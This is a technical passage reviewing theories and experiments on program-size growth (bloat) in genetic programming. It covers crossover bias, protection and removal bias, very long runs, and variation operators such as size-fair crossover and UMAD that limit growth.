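Surprisingly, the theory also predicts that a cap on program length should speed up growth until programs approach the cap. Dignum and Poli found that, without selection, a cap makes very short programs more common, and the theory attributes growth to short, unfit programs. On a four-bit parity problem with normal selection, the most common program length was greater under tighter caps for the first 10 or 15 generations, as predicted. A theory that attributed growth only to the benefits of long programs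 would not obviously predict this.

*Crossover Bias in Genetic Programming* (2007) uses the term "crossover bias" for a different effect. It shows that standard crossover changes visitation length, which is the sum of the sizes of all of a tree's subtrees and depends on how balanced the tree is. It conjectures that this change determines the distribution of tree sizes.

### Limits of the equation

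The size evolution equation constrains explanations of growth but does not itself explain it. In a system with symmetric crossover, any explanation has to involve selection picking larger programs more often than their share of the population. Crossover bias theory and the idea that large programs survive because their inactive code protects their children both meet this condition, so choosing between them takes other evidence. The limiting distribution also calls for caution, because Langdon found a significant departure from it in runs lasting thousands of generations, although the overall shape was close.

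Asymmetric operators and mutation can both change the mean program size without selection. If mutation replaces subtrees that average three nodes with random ones that average five, each mutation adds two nodes on average. This raises the population mean by 0.02 nodes per generation if mutation produces 1% of the children, and by two if it produces all of them. Price's theorem still applies, because its second term measures this change between parents and children. Rules that reject children because of their length can also change the mean size. Dignum and Poli's operator equalisation, for example, accepts or rejects each child to maintain a chosen distribution of lengths.

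Programs can grow even when mutation is neutral in size. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses a process in which a child has the same expected size as its parent, and attributes the remaining tendency to grow entirely to selection. In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied linear programs that vary only by adding or removing random instructions. They argue that, at a given number of edits from the best program, adding an instruction is more likely to produce a better child than removing one. Selection would then keep more additions than removals, even if mutation produced both equally often. No crossover is involved, so crossover bias cannot be the only cause of growth in evolved programs.

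### Switching selection off

The practical test is to run the system with selection switched off and see whether the mean size still drifts. The simplest way to switch it off is to give every program the same score, leaving the operators, their rates and the starting population unchanged. It is better to start from a population saved in the middle of a normal run than from a new one, because an operator may affect large trees differently from small ones.

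If mean program size rises consistently across runs even without selection, the operators are adding code, and the obvious remedy is to change them. If it rises only with selection, the growth depends on a link between size and fitness. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs did not bloat when the search ignored fitness. When the search used fitness, average growth was proportional to the strength of selection.

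A single run can't show whether an operator inflates programs, because mean tree size also drifts by chance. In the crossover-only simulation that began with 100,000 trees of 31 nodes, the mean had fallen to 27.3 after 500 generations, while in a similar simulation with four-input operations it rose from 341 to 362. Smaller populations drift much more. In the limiting distribution with a mean of 31, the standard deviation of tree size is about 39, so with 500 trees, chance moves the mean by about 1.7 nodes in a typical generation and by about 12 over 50 generations. This drift goes in both directions and roughly cancels over many runs, whereas an operator that inflates programs pushes the mean upward in every run.

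The runs should also be fairly short. Langdon points out that a population without selection can drift to very small trees and get stuck there. If every tree is a single node, crossover can only exchange one node for another, so the trees can never grow again. A long test could therefore end with tiny programs even if the operators have no tendency to shrink them.

A constant score does not remove every form of selection. Many systems discard duplicates, reject programs that run too long, or keep a parent when its child breaks a size limit. In Dignum and Poli's experiment, a penalty on repeated programs was enough to produce growth when all scores were equal. These filters have to be off during the test, or their effects will look like faults in the variation operators. Switching them back on one at a time then shows which ones contribute to the growth.

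## Testing whether growth protects programs, and how far it can go

If growth stops when selection is switched off, the next question is why selection favours larger programs. According to crossover bias theory, the main reason is that selection discards tiny ones. Three other explanations apply once a run has stopped improving and almost no child is better than its parents. First, extra code may protect a program's children from damage. Second, crossovers that do no damage may add more code than they remove. Third, long programs may outnumber short ones of the same fitness.

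### Protection from crossover

Once improvements are rare, programs spread by having children that score as well as they do. Suppose two trees have the same score and 100 effective nodes each, and any crossover that lands on an effective node ruins the child. Crossover picks one node at random, so it ruins half the children of a 200-node tree but only 1% of the children of a 10,000-node tree. Large trees also tend to have large children, so the advantage carries over to the next generation and the average size rises. Langdon (2000), in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, traces this idea to Andrew Singleton, whom both Tackett and Lee Altenberg credited in 1994.

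The advantage shrinks as trees get larger. Doubling a tree from 200 nodes to 400 raises the proportion of undamaged children from 50% to 75%, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it only from 99% to 99.5%. If protection drives growth, the pressure to grow should weaken over a run but not disappear.

Protection also depends on how many changes each child receives. Langdon reports that Riccardo Poli showed that a constant mutation rate per node cancels the protection from growth. If every node has a 1% chance of changing, the probability that all 100 effective nodes stay unchanged is 0.99^100, or about 37%, whether the tree has 200 nodes or 10,000.

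### Removal bias

Soule and Foster (1998), in *Removal Bias*, proposed a different cause, which depends on where inactive code sits in a tree. Everything beneath an intron is also inactive, so introns occupy the outer branches. A crossover is certain to be harmless only if the branch it removes lies within an inactive region, so that branch is usually small, but the branch it inserts can be any size.

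In the seven-node tree x + (0 × (y − 3)), the subtree y − 3 is an intron. The three cuts inside it remove 3, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 1.67. If the other parent is an identical tree, the inserted branch averages 2.71 nodes, so these harmless crossovers add about one node on average. At the other four points, where a change can affect the output, crossover removes an average of 3.5 nodes and the child shrinks by about 0.8. Over all seven points the gains and losses cancel, as the size evolution equation requires. The average tree size in the population grows only because selection discards more of the children that shrank.

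### More long programs than short ones

In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) argued that growth is inherent in any search with a fixed scoring function and variable-length programs. Such a search soon finds mostly programs that are no better than the ones it already has. There are usually many more long programs than short ones with any given score, so a search with no preference about length will tend to find longer ones. Some researchers call this explanation "drift".

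With six inputs and four two-input operations, there are 84 times as many trees of 23 nodes as of 21. According to Langdon, the proportion of programs with each score hardly changes with length above some size that depends on the problem. If the same proportion of 21-node and 23-node trees solves a problem, there are 84 solutions with 23 nodes for every one with 21.

The difficulty with this argument is that crossover builds children from existing parents instead of drawing from all possible programs. On average, it inserts as much code as it removes, so the abundance of long programs can raise the average size under crossover only if longer children are more likely to keep their parents' fitness, which protection and removal bias also predict.

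### Experiments that try to separate the causes

Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection on the Santa Fe trail problem, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. Like Tackett, they found that selection by fitness caused the growth. This fits all three explanations, since each relies on selection to discard worse children.

Langdon (1998) later ran a sharper test on the same problem, using mutation instead of crossover. The experiment compared population search with simulated annealing and two kinds of hill climbing, which all work on one program at a time. One version of the mutation chose trees without regard to length, so it mostly sampled large trees, which are more numerous. The other version was neutral in length.

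| Search method | Mutation with no length preference | Length-neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| One program at a time | Bloat | No bloat |
| Population | Bloat | Bloat |

The abundance of long programs can explain the bloat in the upper row, but more reliable reproduction cannot, because a method that keeps only one program has no competing families of programs. In the lower row, programs bloated even when mutation was neutral in length, which suggests that competition within the population contributed. Langdon concluded that both causes were real, because unbiased operators tend to sample bigger trees and longer programs usually reproduce more accurately.

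Terence Soule divided the causes of growth differently in a doctoral thesis that used three test problems from unrelated fields. Soule found that protection was definitely a cause but could not explain all of the growth, and that removal bias was large enough to explain the rest. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) also found protection incomplete as an explanation, but they attributed bloat primarily to the way fitness is distributed among possible programs. The disagreement was mainly about which cause mattered most rather than between rival camps, since Soule co-wrote that chapter.

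In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002), Soule and Robert Heckendorn compared protection, removal bias and drift as explanations for code growth. They first added mutations that swap a single node for another of the same kind. These mutations add no code themselves, so if code growth increases, the likely reason is that programs now face more damage and gain more from protection. Growth did increase, and they took this as strong evidence for protection.

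Soule and Heckendorn then compared the sizes of the branches that crossover removed and inserted with the resulting changes in fitness. Removing a larger branch tended to do more harm, while the size of the inserted branch mattered much less, as removal bias predicts. They thought that this asymmetry also seemed to refute drift, presumably because, if fit long programs are abundant, large insertions should help and large removals should harm.

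These results do not rule out the search-space explanation. A defender can point to the single-program searches, which bloated without any competition between families. Langdon, Soule and colleagues had already described mechanisms of growth and related them to the shape of the search space. On that view, removal bias is one way crossover finds the more numerous long programs, so evidence for removal bias does not count against the broader explanation. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the search-space explanation harder to test, because almost any mechanism that leads to longer programs would fit it.

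Sean Luke challenged the protection explanation more directly. In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000), he prevented inviable code, a type of intron, from spreading through the population. If such code caused growth by protecting programs, growth should have slowed, but it increased. Luke concluded that introns are a symptom of growth. In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming* (2003), he proposed that growth depends on how far changes are from the root. Changes deep in a tree are less likely to harm the child, and larger trees offer deeper places to make them. Deep changes also remove smaller subtrees, which makes the child larger.

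Luke's results are evidence against introns as the cause of growth, but not against protection in general. In Luke's model, large trees still have more reliable children because their depth protects them, whether or not the code at the point of change is strictly an intron.

All the explanations can therefore be partly true, because they describe different steps. Large trees suffer less from crossover, harmless crossovers tend to enlarge them, and there are many larger programs with the same score to find. How much each cause contributes should depend on the operators and the search method. Langdon's 1998 table shows this most clearly, because changing either one changed which cause could operate.

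### Growth after a perfect score

Most of these experiments were short, but Langdon's 2017 runs continued for thousands of generations after the trees had solved their logic problem, the 6-multiplexer. Two of its six inputs form an address, and the program must return whichever of the other four the address selects. A perfect program scores 64, one point for each possible combination of inputs. The trees used the operations AND, OR, NAND (the negation of AND) and NOR (the negation of OR), and only crossover changed the population of 500.

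In a typical run, generation 312 was the first in which every tree had a perfect score. Fitness could not improve after that, but growth continued. A tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 were effective, and one from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 were effective. A random crossover point in the earlier tree would land on effective code less than 1% of the time.

Crossover still occasionally produced imperfect children. After generation 312, a third of the generations had none, 28% had one and 18% had two. Even one imperfect child allows selection by fitness, because it enters about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that pick each generation's parents and almost always loses to a perfect rival. If it is smaller than average, its failure to reproduce slightly raises the mean size of the next generation.

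The imperfect children did tend to be small. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. In 90% of cases, the first parent, which supplies the child's root and usually most of its code, was smaller than the population average, as we would expect if larger programs were better protected. There was also removal bias, since 51% of the damaged children were smaller than their first parent and only 30% were larger. But crossover removed little code compared with the difference in size between those parents and the average tree. Protection therefore contributed much more to growth in this run than removal bias did.

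Langdon also found that large trees did not protect their descendants by carrying spare copies of the solution. For thousands of generations, the average tree contained almost exactly one subtree with a perfect score, usually the whole tree.

### How constant subtrees shield the core

After crossover, the fraction of children that scored worse than their parents was often far smaller than introns in the strict sense could explain. The difference came mostly from subtrees whose output is the same for all 64 combinations of inputs. One example is D0 AND (D0 NAND D0), where D0 is one of the inputs. D0 NAND D0 is the reverse of D0, so the whole subtree always outputs 0 and could be replaced with a plain 0 without changing the program's output.

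Like y − y, such a subtree is not an intron, because a change inside it can matter. In a constant subtree with thousands of nodes, however, a change deep inside usually disappears before it reaches the top. Langdon measured how often this protection failed over the 500 generations after generation 312:

| Place where crossover changed the tree | Share of children | Imperfect children per generation | Approximate risk per child |
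|---|---|---|---|
| Below the top of a constant subtree | 99.6% | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Anywhere else | 0.4% | 0.8 | 40% |

A crossover outside the constant subtrees was about 100 times as likely to do damage as one inside them. The evolved trees had a small core of effective code around the root, with constants around it and huge, disposable branches below the constants. The core hardly changed over thousands of generations. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the whole population fitted into the same 721 positions near the root. Almost all the trees shared 82 effective nodes.

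These results favour the protection explanation, but in a form closer to Luke's than to the original intron theory. They also suggest why Luke could suppress one type of intron without stopping growth, since other code can provide the same protection.

### Information loss in deep programs

Deep trees can absorb changes because most operations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8, so the result does not reveal the inputs. In the multiplexer trees, each input is 1 in half of the 64 cases, so it carries one bit of information per case. The AND of two different inputs is 1 in a quarter of the cases, so it carries 0.81 bits. A deterministic operation cannot restore information that an earlier one has lost. After enough operations, no information may be left, and the subtree's output is then constant.

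Changes to a program can vanish in the same way. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured this in ten trees that had evolved to produce the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The population had 50,000 trees, and the runs lasted 1,000 generations with no size limit. Five of the ten selected trees reproduced all 20 training values exactly. The ten trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes each, and 487,186 in total.

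Langdon replaced each node's value with a random 32-bit integer while the program was running, once for each of the 20 test cases. Of the 9,743,720 separate replacements, 99.7% left the output unchanged. The smallest tree was the most sensitive, with about 7.5% of its nodes able to affect the output on at least one test case. In another tree, with 53,305 nodes, 0.03% could.

The chance that a disturbance reaches the output falls exponentially with the number of levels it must pass through, between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). Each additional level therefore reduces the chance by 18% to 28%, and a hundredfold reduction takes 14 to 23 levels. In most of the trees, more than 99% of the disturbances that reached the output started within eight levels of the root. No disturbance that started more than 31 levels down reached the output.

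Adding 1 to a value had almost the same effect as replacing it with a random number because of how these trees lost information. About a fifth of the disturbances that ended at the same node in all 20 cases stopped at a multiplication by zero, which gives zero whatever the size of the other number. The rest stopped at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers. This function returns the same default value for any invalid position, whether the position is slightly or wildly wrong.

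The experiment changed values rather than code, so it did not measure the survival of actual children. But it supports Luke's claim that depth matters and gives a reason why, since a crossover far from the root may change many intermediate values without changing any output. This also makes testing harder, because a mistake deep in a program may not show up in any test result but may still affect the output on an untested input.

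### Why trees shrink, and a proposed limit

Protection is less useful when crossover rarely produces a worse child. If every tree in the multiplexer population has a perfect score, selection picks parents at random, and the average size is as likely to fall as to rise. Langdon saw populations shrink over many generations, even though long solutions still vastly outnumbered short ones. This counts against the simplest version of the search-space explanation, because under crossover an abundance of long programs is not enough to raise the average size if no child is worse than the others.

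Some declines in tree size lasted too long and were too consistent to be a simple random walk. Langdon suspected that the population had found smaller trees that were unusually resistant to crossover, but could not find hard evidence for this.

A prolonged decline eventually undermines itself. As trees shrink, crossover hits their cores more often, imperfect children reappear, and selection starts to favour larger trees again. Langdon used this balance to estimate where growth should lose its driving force. If a tree of size S has a core of size C, one crossover hits the core with probability C/S. A population of N trees should therefore have about N × C/S such hits per generation. That number falls to one when

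    S = N × C

For a population of 500 and an average core of 497 nodes, the limit is 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes. Populations should fluctuate around this program size rather than stay below it. The estimate is rough because it counts only damage to the core, while about 70% of the imperfect children in the period covered by the table above came from changes below constants.

To test the idea, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 for up to 100,000 generations, with no cap on tree size. If their cores are no larger than those in the bigger population, the formula predicts a limit of about 25,000 nodes. Across the runs, the median of the population's average size was 42,507 nodes, the right order of magnitude. But the largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end of each run, the average tree was between 0.01% and 6% of the size of that run's largest.

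The repeated collapses show that growth in these populations was not endless. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because only two of the ten runs found a perfect solution and nobody measured the size of the cores. A better test would be to run several population sizes and check whether the typical tree size rises in proportion to them.

### How fast trees grow

Protection alone is not enough to predict how fast programs grow. Langdon notes that repeatedly applying the intron argument had led to false predictions of exponential growth. In 1999 he predicted slower growth, based on his observations that tree depth under standard crossover increased by a roughly constant number of levels per generation and that the trees' shapes came to resemble those of random binary trees.

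The average depth of a large random binary tree with S nodes is about √(2πS). Turning this around gives

    S ≈ depth² ÷ 2π

A random tree 100 levels deep therefore has about 1,600 nodes, and one 200 levels deep has about 6,400. If depth rises in proportion to the number of generations, size should rise with the square of that number. The square-root formula is accurate only for trees of more than about 1,000 nodes. For smaller trees, Langdon expected size to rise with the number of generations raised to a power of about 1.3, with the exponent approaching 2 as the trees grew.

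Langdon tested this in 2000 with runs of up to 600 generations on two problems. One was to find a formula for x⁴ − x², with a population of 50. Nine of the ten runs bloated, and the tenth became stuck on a three-node tree. Average depth rose by about 2.4 levels per generation. The growth exponent was about 1.0 when fitted to generations 12 to 50. It was 1.9, close to the predicted limit, when fitted to generations 12 to 400.

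The other problem was the 6-multiplexer, with a population of 500. Depth rose by only 0.6 levels per generation, and the exponent reached only 1.5. Growth was slower because selection was weaker, as protection would predict. Crossover had largely stopped doing damage, and in a growing share of tournaments all seven trees had equal scores. Tree size could not explain the shortfall, because the trees were large enough for the square-root formula to apply.

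The successful prediction for x⁴ − x² does not show that the abundance of long programs causes bloat. Langdon measured the steady increase in depth and put it into the calculation; the theory did not predict it. The random shape is not decisive either, because repeated crossover produces random trees even without selection. The calculation does provide a practical estimate, however. From the growth in depth on a similar problem, Langdon estimated that an average tree would reach a commonly used depth limit of 17 levels by about generation 12. In the test run, limited and unlimited populations began to diverge at about that point.

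### Runs of up to a million generations

The multiplexer has only 65 possible scores, so a population soon runs out of improvements. A problem with continuous errors can offer small gains for much longer. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved formulas to match x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. They used populations of 4,000, 500 and 48, and the largest trees had almost 400 million nodes.

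Growth exponents ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 in the ten runs with 4,000 trees, and from 1.4 to 2.2 in the six runs with 500. Growth was therefore mostly slower than quadratic, as predicted, but the exponents were fitted to generations 10 to 1,000 and provide little evidence about later stages.

In one run with 500 trees, growth continued under very little selection. All 500 trees had the same fitness in 30% of generations. The last improvement came in generation 108,763 and took over the population within about six generations. Over the remaining 2,819 generations, an average of only 0.38 trees per generation were less fit than the rest, but the average tree size still doubled. Langdon and Banzhaf attribute this growth to the slight remaining selection pressure.

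Four of the eleven runs with 48 trees lasted a million generations, but they were not the most successful. Three went through repeated cycles of growth and collapse, and each found only 7 to 11 improvements. In the fourth, more than 90% of the population settled on trees of five nodes, which crossover could copy reliably. Small trees can therefore persist if they resist damage, which an explanation based only on the abundance of long programs would not predict.

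The late improvements came in other runs, including one with 48 trees that found its last improvement in generation 752,071, in a tree of more than 13 million nodes. The runs with 4,000 trees typically made more than a thousand small improvements, and nine of the ten ended within 0.01 of the target at all 48 points. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Convergence* (2022) likewise found that fitness kept evolving in formula-finding runs even as a growing region around the root became nearly identical across the population.

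These gains show that a huge tree can still improve, but they do not justify its size. The target, (x × x × x − x) squared, can be written exactly in 15 nodes with the operations Langdon and Banzhaf supplied, while the trees of millions of nodes were only approaching it in tiny steps. Langdon and Banzhaf left open whether growth on continuous problems would eventually stop if memory were unlimited.

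Very long runs can keep producing improvements in linear programs as well as in trees. In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved programs of up to 4 million instructions to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic sequence. The runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and typically produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. This does not show that the programs needed millions of instructions, because the count does not indicate how large the improvements were or whether shorter programs could have achieved them.

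In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) found that long, fit linear programs were also robust to crossover and mutation, but that they lost information differently from trees. Almost all of their instructions moved information between registers without losing any, although each program as a whole steadily lost information until little more remained than the target contained. The protective effect of size therefore extends beyond trees, but the explanation for trees, that each level absorbs part of a disturbance, may not apply unchanged to linear programs.

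## Choosing variation operators that do not inflate programs

Two properties of a variation operator affect growth: the expected size of a child compared with its parent, and whether larger programs have children that are less likely to lose fitness. If they do, selection favours size even when the operator adds no code on average. Standard subtree crossover preserves mean size, but larger trees have children that are less likely to lose fitness, and the crossovers that do no harm tend to add code.

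### Matching what crossover inserts to what it removes

Langdon's *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* (1999) describes a crossover whose expected change in program size is zero at each cut, not just on average across the whole tree. It picks the parents and the first cut in the usual way, then counts the nodes, s, in the branch to be removed. The replacement can have at most 2s + 1 nodes, and has exactly s with probability 1/s. The algorithm divides the remaining probability between smaller and larger branches so that the expected gains and losses cancel.

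Suppose the branch being replaced has 5 nodes, and the second parent has branches of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 11 nodes. The second parent's 5-node branch is chosen with probability 0.2. The shorter branches would remove 3 nodes on average and the longer ones would add 5, so the shorter ones get a total probability of 0.5 and the longer ones 0.3. The expected change in size is 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.

Homologous crossover chooses the size in the same way, then takes the branch of that size whose position in the second parent is closest to the position of the cut in the first. The idea is that code is more likely to work in a place similar to the one it came from.

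Langdon compared the operators on four problems, running each combination 50 times for 50 generations with no size limit. The standard method of creating the first generation produced trees that averaged about 14 nodes.

| Problem | Final mean size: standard | Size-fair | Homologous | Runs solved: standard | Size-fair | Homologous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ − 2x³ + x | 752 | 116 | 85 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
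| x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² | 735 | 119 | 105 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| 6-multiplexer | 731 | 138 | 121 | 39 | 47 | 46 |
| 11-multiplexer | 684 | 176 | 156 | 37 | 49 | 47 |

The new operators cut the final size by 74% to 89%, but the trees still grew at least sixfold. Langdon suggested that matching the sizes had suppressed removal bias, and that the remaining growth probably came from protection. The limit on the size of the inserted branch may also have helped.

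Langdon concluded that the new operators performed at least as well as the original, but the results for other starting populations are more mixed. When the 11-multiplexer runs began with larger trees, size-fair crossover solved the problem 43 times and standard crossover 10 times. When they began with trees spread evenly over a range of sizes, standard crossover solved it 36 times and size-fair crossover 18 times, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The effect on fitness therefore seems to depend on the starting population, while the reduction in size appeared in every comparison.

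Another drawback of homologous crossover is that 16% of its children on the first problem were exact copies of their first parent, compared with 7% for size-fair crossover and 5% for standard crossover. It also solved the problems little better than size-fair crossover did, which Langdon found disappointing.

### Hoist and shrink mutation

Hoist mutation replaces a program with one of its own subtrees. Shrink mutation replaces a random subtree with a single variable or constant. Neither can make a program larger, but hoist mutation usually removes much more. The subtrees of a random binary tree with about 1,000 nodes average roughly 39 nodes. If every node is equally likely to be picked, hoist mutation leaves about 39 nodes on average, while shrink mutation leaves about 960.

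The typical result is more extreme than these averages suggest. Slightly more than half the nodes in a binary tree are tips, so more than half of hoist mutations produce a one-node program, and more than half of shrink mutations just swap one tip for another.

A smaller child also has to survive selection. In Langdon's long multiplexer runs, usually only the whole tree had a perfect score, so hoisting almost any smaller subtree would have lost the solution. The Python library gplearn uses a less disruptive version of hoist mutation that replaces a subtree with part of that subtree, so the code near the root is kept.

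Shrink mutation does less damage because most of its cuts fall far from the root. But it also makes one change per child, so large trees keep their advantage. At a typical mutation rate of 1%, it would lower the mean size of a population of 1,000-node trees by only about 0.4 nodes per generation, whereas the trees in the table above gained about 15 per generation under standard crossover.

### Crossovers for linear programs

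The simplest crossover for linear programs joins the first part of one parent to the last part of another. If it chooses the two cut points independently, two parents with 100 instructions each can produce a child with anywhere from 2 to 200. In *Crossover operators to control size growth in linear GP*, Chu and Rowe (2008) compared this operator with two that keep the child's length close to its first parent's. They evolved binary strings instead of programs, in populations of 1,000, with no mutation and a cap of 200,000 bits.

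| Rule for the child's length | No selection | Goal: exactly 18 ones | Goal: as many leading ones as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Average of about 380, with large swings | Some strings reached the cap | Quickly reached the cap, the best possible result |
| Within 10 digits of the first parent | One narrow band of lengths, different in each run | Average fell to 25–35 | Still below 45,000 at the end |
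| Within 10% of the first parent | Fell to about 200 or less | Average fell to 25–35 | Quickly reached the cap |

A string needs only 18 digits to hold exactly 18 ones, so strings of 200,000 digits are plainly bloated. The other goal, to have as many leading ones as possible, rewards length, so it tests whether an operator allows useful growth. Only the 10% rule did well on both goals. Chu and Rowe explain that long strings can change length by large amounts but short ones cannot, so a population that becomes short tends to stay short. Percentage changes also favour shorter strings, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original length.

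(Their conclusion recommends the balanced operator under the label O2, but by their own definitions O2 is the 10-digit rule and O3 is the 10% rule.)

These problems were deliberately easy, so the experiment does not show how well the 10% rule works when good solutions are rare. The 10-digit rule can trap a population near a length that is too short for the task.

### One change per program or a fixed rate per instruction

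Controlling the size of each change does not remove the protection that inactive code provides. Suppose a program has S instructions, of which C are effective, and changing any effective instruction ruins the child. The chance that the child escapes damage depends on how the operator chooses where to make changes:

    one random change per program:          1 − C/S
    each instruction changes with rate m:   (1 − m)^C

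If mutation changes one random instruction per program, adding inactive code makes the change less likely to do damage. This protection disappears when each instruction mutates at a fixed rate, because the risk then depends on the number of effective instructions and not on total length. At a rate of 1%, doing the same job with 50 effective instructions instead of 100 raises the chance of escaping damage from about 37% to about 61%.

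Spector and Helmuth (2013), in *ULTRA! Uniform Linear Transformation with Repair and Alternation in Genetic Programming*, adopted the design rule that all the code a child inherits should be about equally likely to mutate. One reason they gave was the bloat caused by protection against crossover. Helmuth, Spector and colleagues (2016) argue that operators on trees cannot fully follow this rule, which is one reason to use linear programs. The rule may also help the search improve programs, because code that makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve, as Banzhaf and Bakurov point out.

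### Uniform mutation by addition and deletion

Ordinary mutation replaces old code with new code. *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2018) separates insertion from deletion. Its operator, UMAD, first goes through the parent program and, with probability a at each instruction, inserts a random instruction before or after it. It then goes through the resulting program and deletes each instruction with probability d.

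If the parent has L instructions, the first step produces L(1 + a) on average, and the second keeps a fraction 1 − d of them. For the child to have the same expected length as its parent,

    L(1 + a)(1 − d) = L
    1 − d = 1/(1 + a)
    d = a/(1 + a)

For an addition rate a of 0.1, the deletion rate d that keeps average length constant is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. A program of 100 instructions grows to 110 on average and then loses 10. Setting d to 0.1 would leave an average of 99, because deletion acts on the longer program. The lengths of individual children still vary, with a standard deviation of about four instructions in this example.

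Separating the steps also gives the search more routes to a solution. Suppose the parent is ABC, the goal is ADC, and losing A or C would be fatal. Replacement has to change B to D in one step. With separate additions and deletions, the search can also go through AC, ABDC or ADBC.

Helmuth and colleagues tested UMAD in PushGP, a system that evolves linear genomes and translates them into programs in the Push language. They used 25 problems from introductory programming textbooks, with 100 runs of each. A run counted as a success only if its program also passed held-out tests. The older operators in the comparison were mainly a crossover and a mutation that replaced 1% of instructions.

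| Operator | Average change in length per child | Successes in 2,500 runs | Problems significantly better than older operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-neutral UMAD (a = 0.09, d = 0.0826) | 0 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Shrinking UMAD (d = 0.1) | −1.9% | 1,008 | 11 |
| Growing UMAD (d = 0.0652) | +1.9% | 861 | 5 |
| Either additions or deletions in each child | About 0 | 943 | 6 |
| Replacement of 9% of instructions | 0 | 886 | 6 |
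| Older operators | Not fixed | 682 | – |

Much of the improvement over the older operators probably came from changing more instructions, since replacement at a 9% rate also did much better than they did. The evidence on size comes from comparing UMAD's three versions. The growing version did significantly worse than the size-neutral one on two problems, while the shrinking version did about as well as the size-neutral one and produced far shorter programs.

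Program lengths still drifted under size-neutral UMAD. The average rose from 100 or 200 instructions to more than 500 in some runs and fell to around 50 in others. With the shrinking version, lengths fell quickly and then levelled off, probably because even shorter programs could rarely do the task. The growing version pushed programs to the length cap, and the system replaced children that exceeded it with random programs.

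High mutation rates can also reduce success. With a = 0.1, the chance that 100 given instructions all survive deletion is (1/1.1)^100, or about 1 in 14,000, so a program that needs all of them would almost never pass on the full set. Doubling the addition rate from 0.09 to 0.18 cut successes from 61 to 17 on one problem and from 38 to 13 on another. Using crossover for half the children also reduced success significantly on two of three problems.

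*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) describes UMAD as the quasi-standard mutation operator in PushGP. *Knowledge-Driven Program Synthesis via Adaptive Replacement Mutation and Auto-constructed Subprogram Archives* (2022) used the original rates of 0.09 and 0.0826. *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (Ni and Spector, 2024) gives 0.1 as the default.

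Ni and Spector also let each program carry its own mutation rate, which could evolve. The rates soon became very low, because most mutations are harmful and programs that mutate less have fewer damaged children. Of these 300 runs, 71 succeeded, compared with 137 for the fixed rate and 130 for a controller that favored rates according to their best results. A per-instruction mutation rate therefore removes the advantage of inactive code only if selection cannot lower the rate.

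### Rearrangements that favour compact genomes

Studies of simulated genomes, where noncoding DNA corresponds to inactive code, suggest that mutation can also make size a disadvantage. In *A long-term evolutionary pressure on the amount of noncoding DNA*, Beslon, Knibbe and colleagues (2007) found that high mutation rates led to compact genomes even though the simulation did not penalize size, while noncoding DNA accumulated at low rates. The genomes tended towards a size at which the best individual left about one offspring per generation that had no mutations or only harmless ones.

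Luiselli, Banse and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction*, explain this with two opposing forces. The first favours growth, because adding DNA is less likely to do harm than removing it. In their model, a deletion is fatal if it removes any part of a gene, while a duplication that copies part of a gene can be harmless if the copy leaves out the gene's start and lands between genes. When half the genome is noncoding, a random deletion is about half as likely to be harmless as a random duplication.

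The second force comes from the size of the rearrangements. A longer genome undergoes more rearrangements, and each tends to affect a longer stretch, so extra noncoding DNA raises the risk to the genes instead of shielding them. Adding k bases lowers a lineage's effective fitness by about 2kμ, where μ is the rate per base of each of the two kinds of rearrangement. At a rate of one in a million, an extra 1,000 bases lower it by about 0.2%. Genome size settles where the two forces balance.

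The model had no such balance when it contained only insertions and deletions of fewer than 50 bases. Longer genomes had more of these small mutations, but a larger share fell harmlessly between genes, so the noncoding part grew without limit unless deletions were sufficiently more common than insertions. UMAD also makes small, local changes, so by analogy its size-neutral version may still allow slow growth. A slight bias towards deletion is therefore a sensible precaution. The comparable operator for programs would copy or delete stretches in proportion to program length, at a fixed rate per instruction.

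Shrinking a genome can also remove useful code. In *Genome Streamlining*, Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024) started from five simulated lines whose genomes averaged 14,046 bases, 69% of them coding. Over two million generations, multiplying either the population size or the mutation rate by four raised the coding share to about 80%, and multiplying by 16 raised it to about 88%. The larger populations lost almost only noncoding DNA, whereas higher mutation rates also removed coding DNA.

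This effect of population size is the opposite of what is predicted for subtree crossover, where larger populations should bloat faster. The difference makes sense if larger populations respond to smaller differences in the safety of offspring. They would then favour large programs when size makes offspring safer, and small programs when it makes them less safe.

Growth can also benefit simulated organisms. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* reports that insertions were significantly more beneficial than deletions along successful lines of descent, and that new abilities often followed insertions. An operator that suppresses all growth would have prevented these gains.

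### Fixed-length genomes

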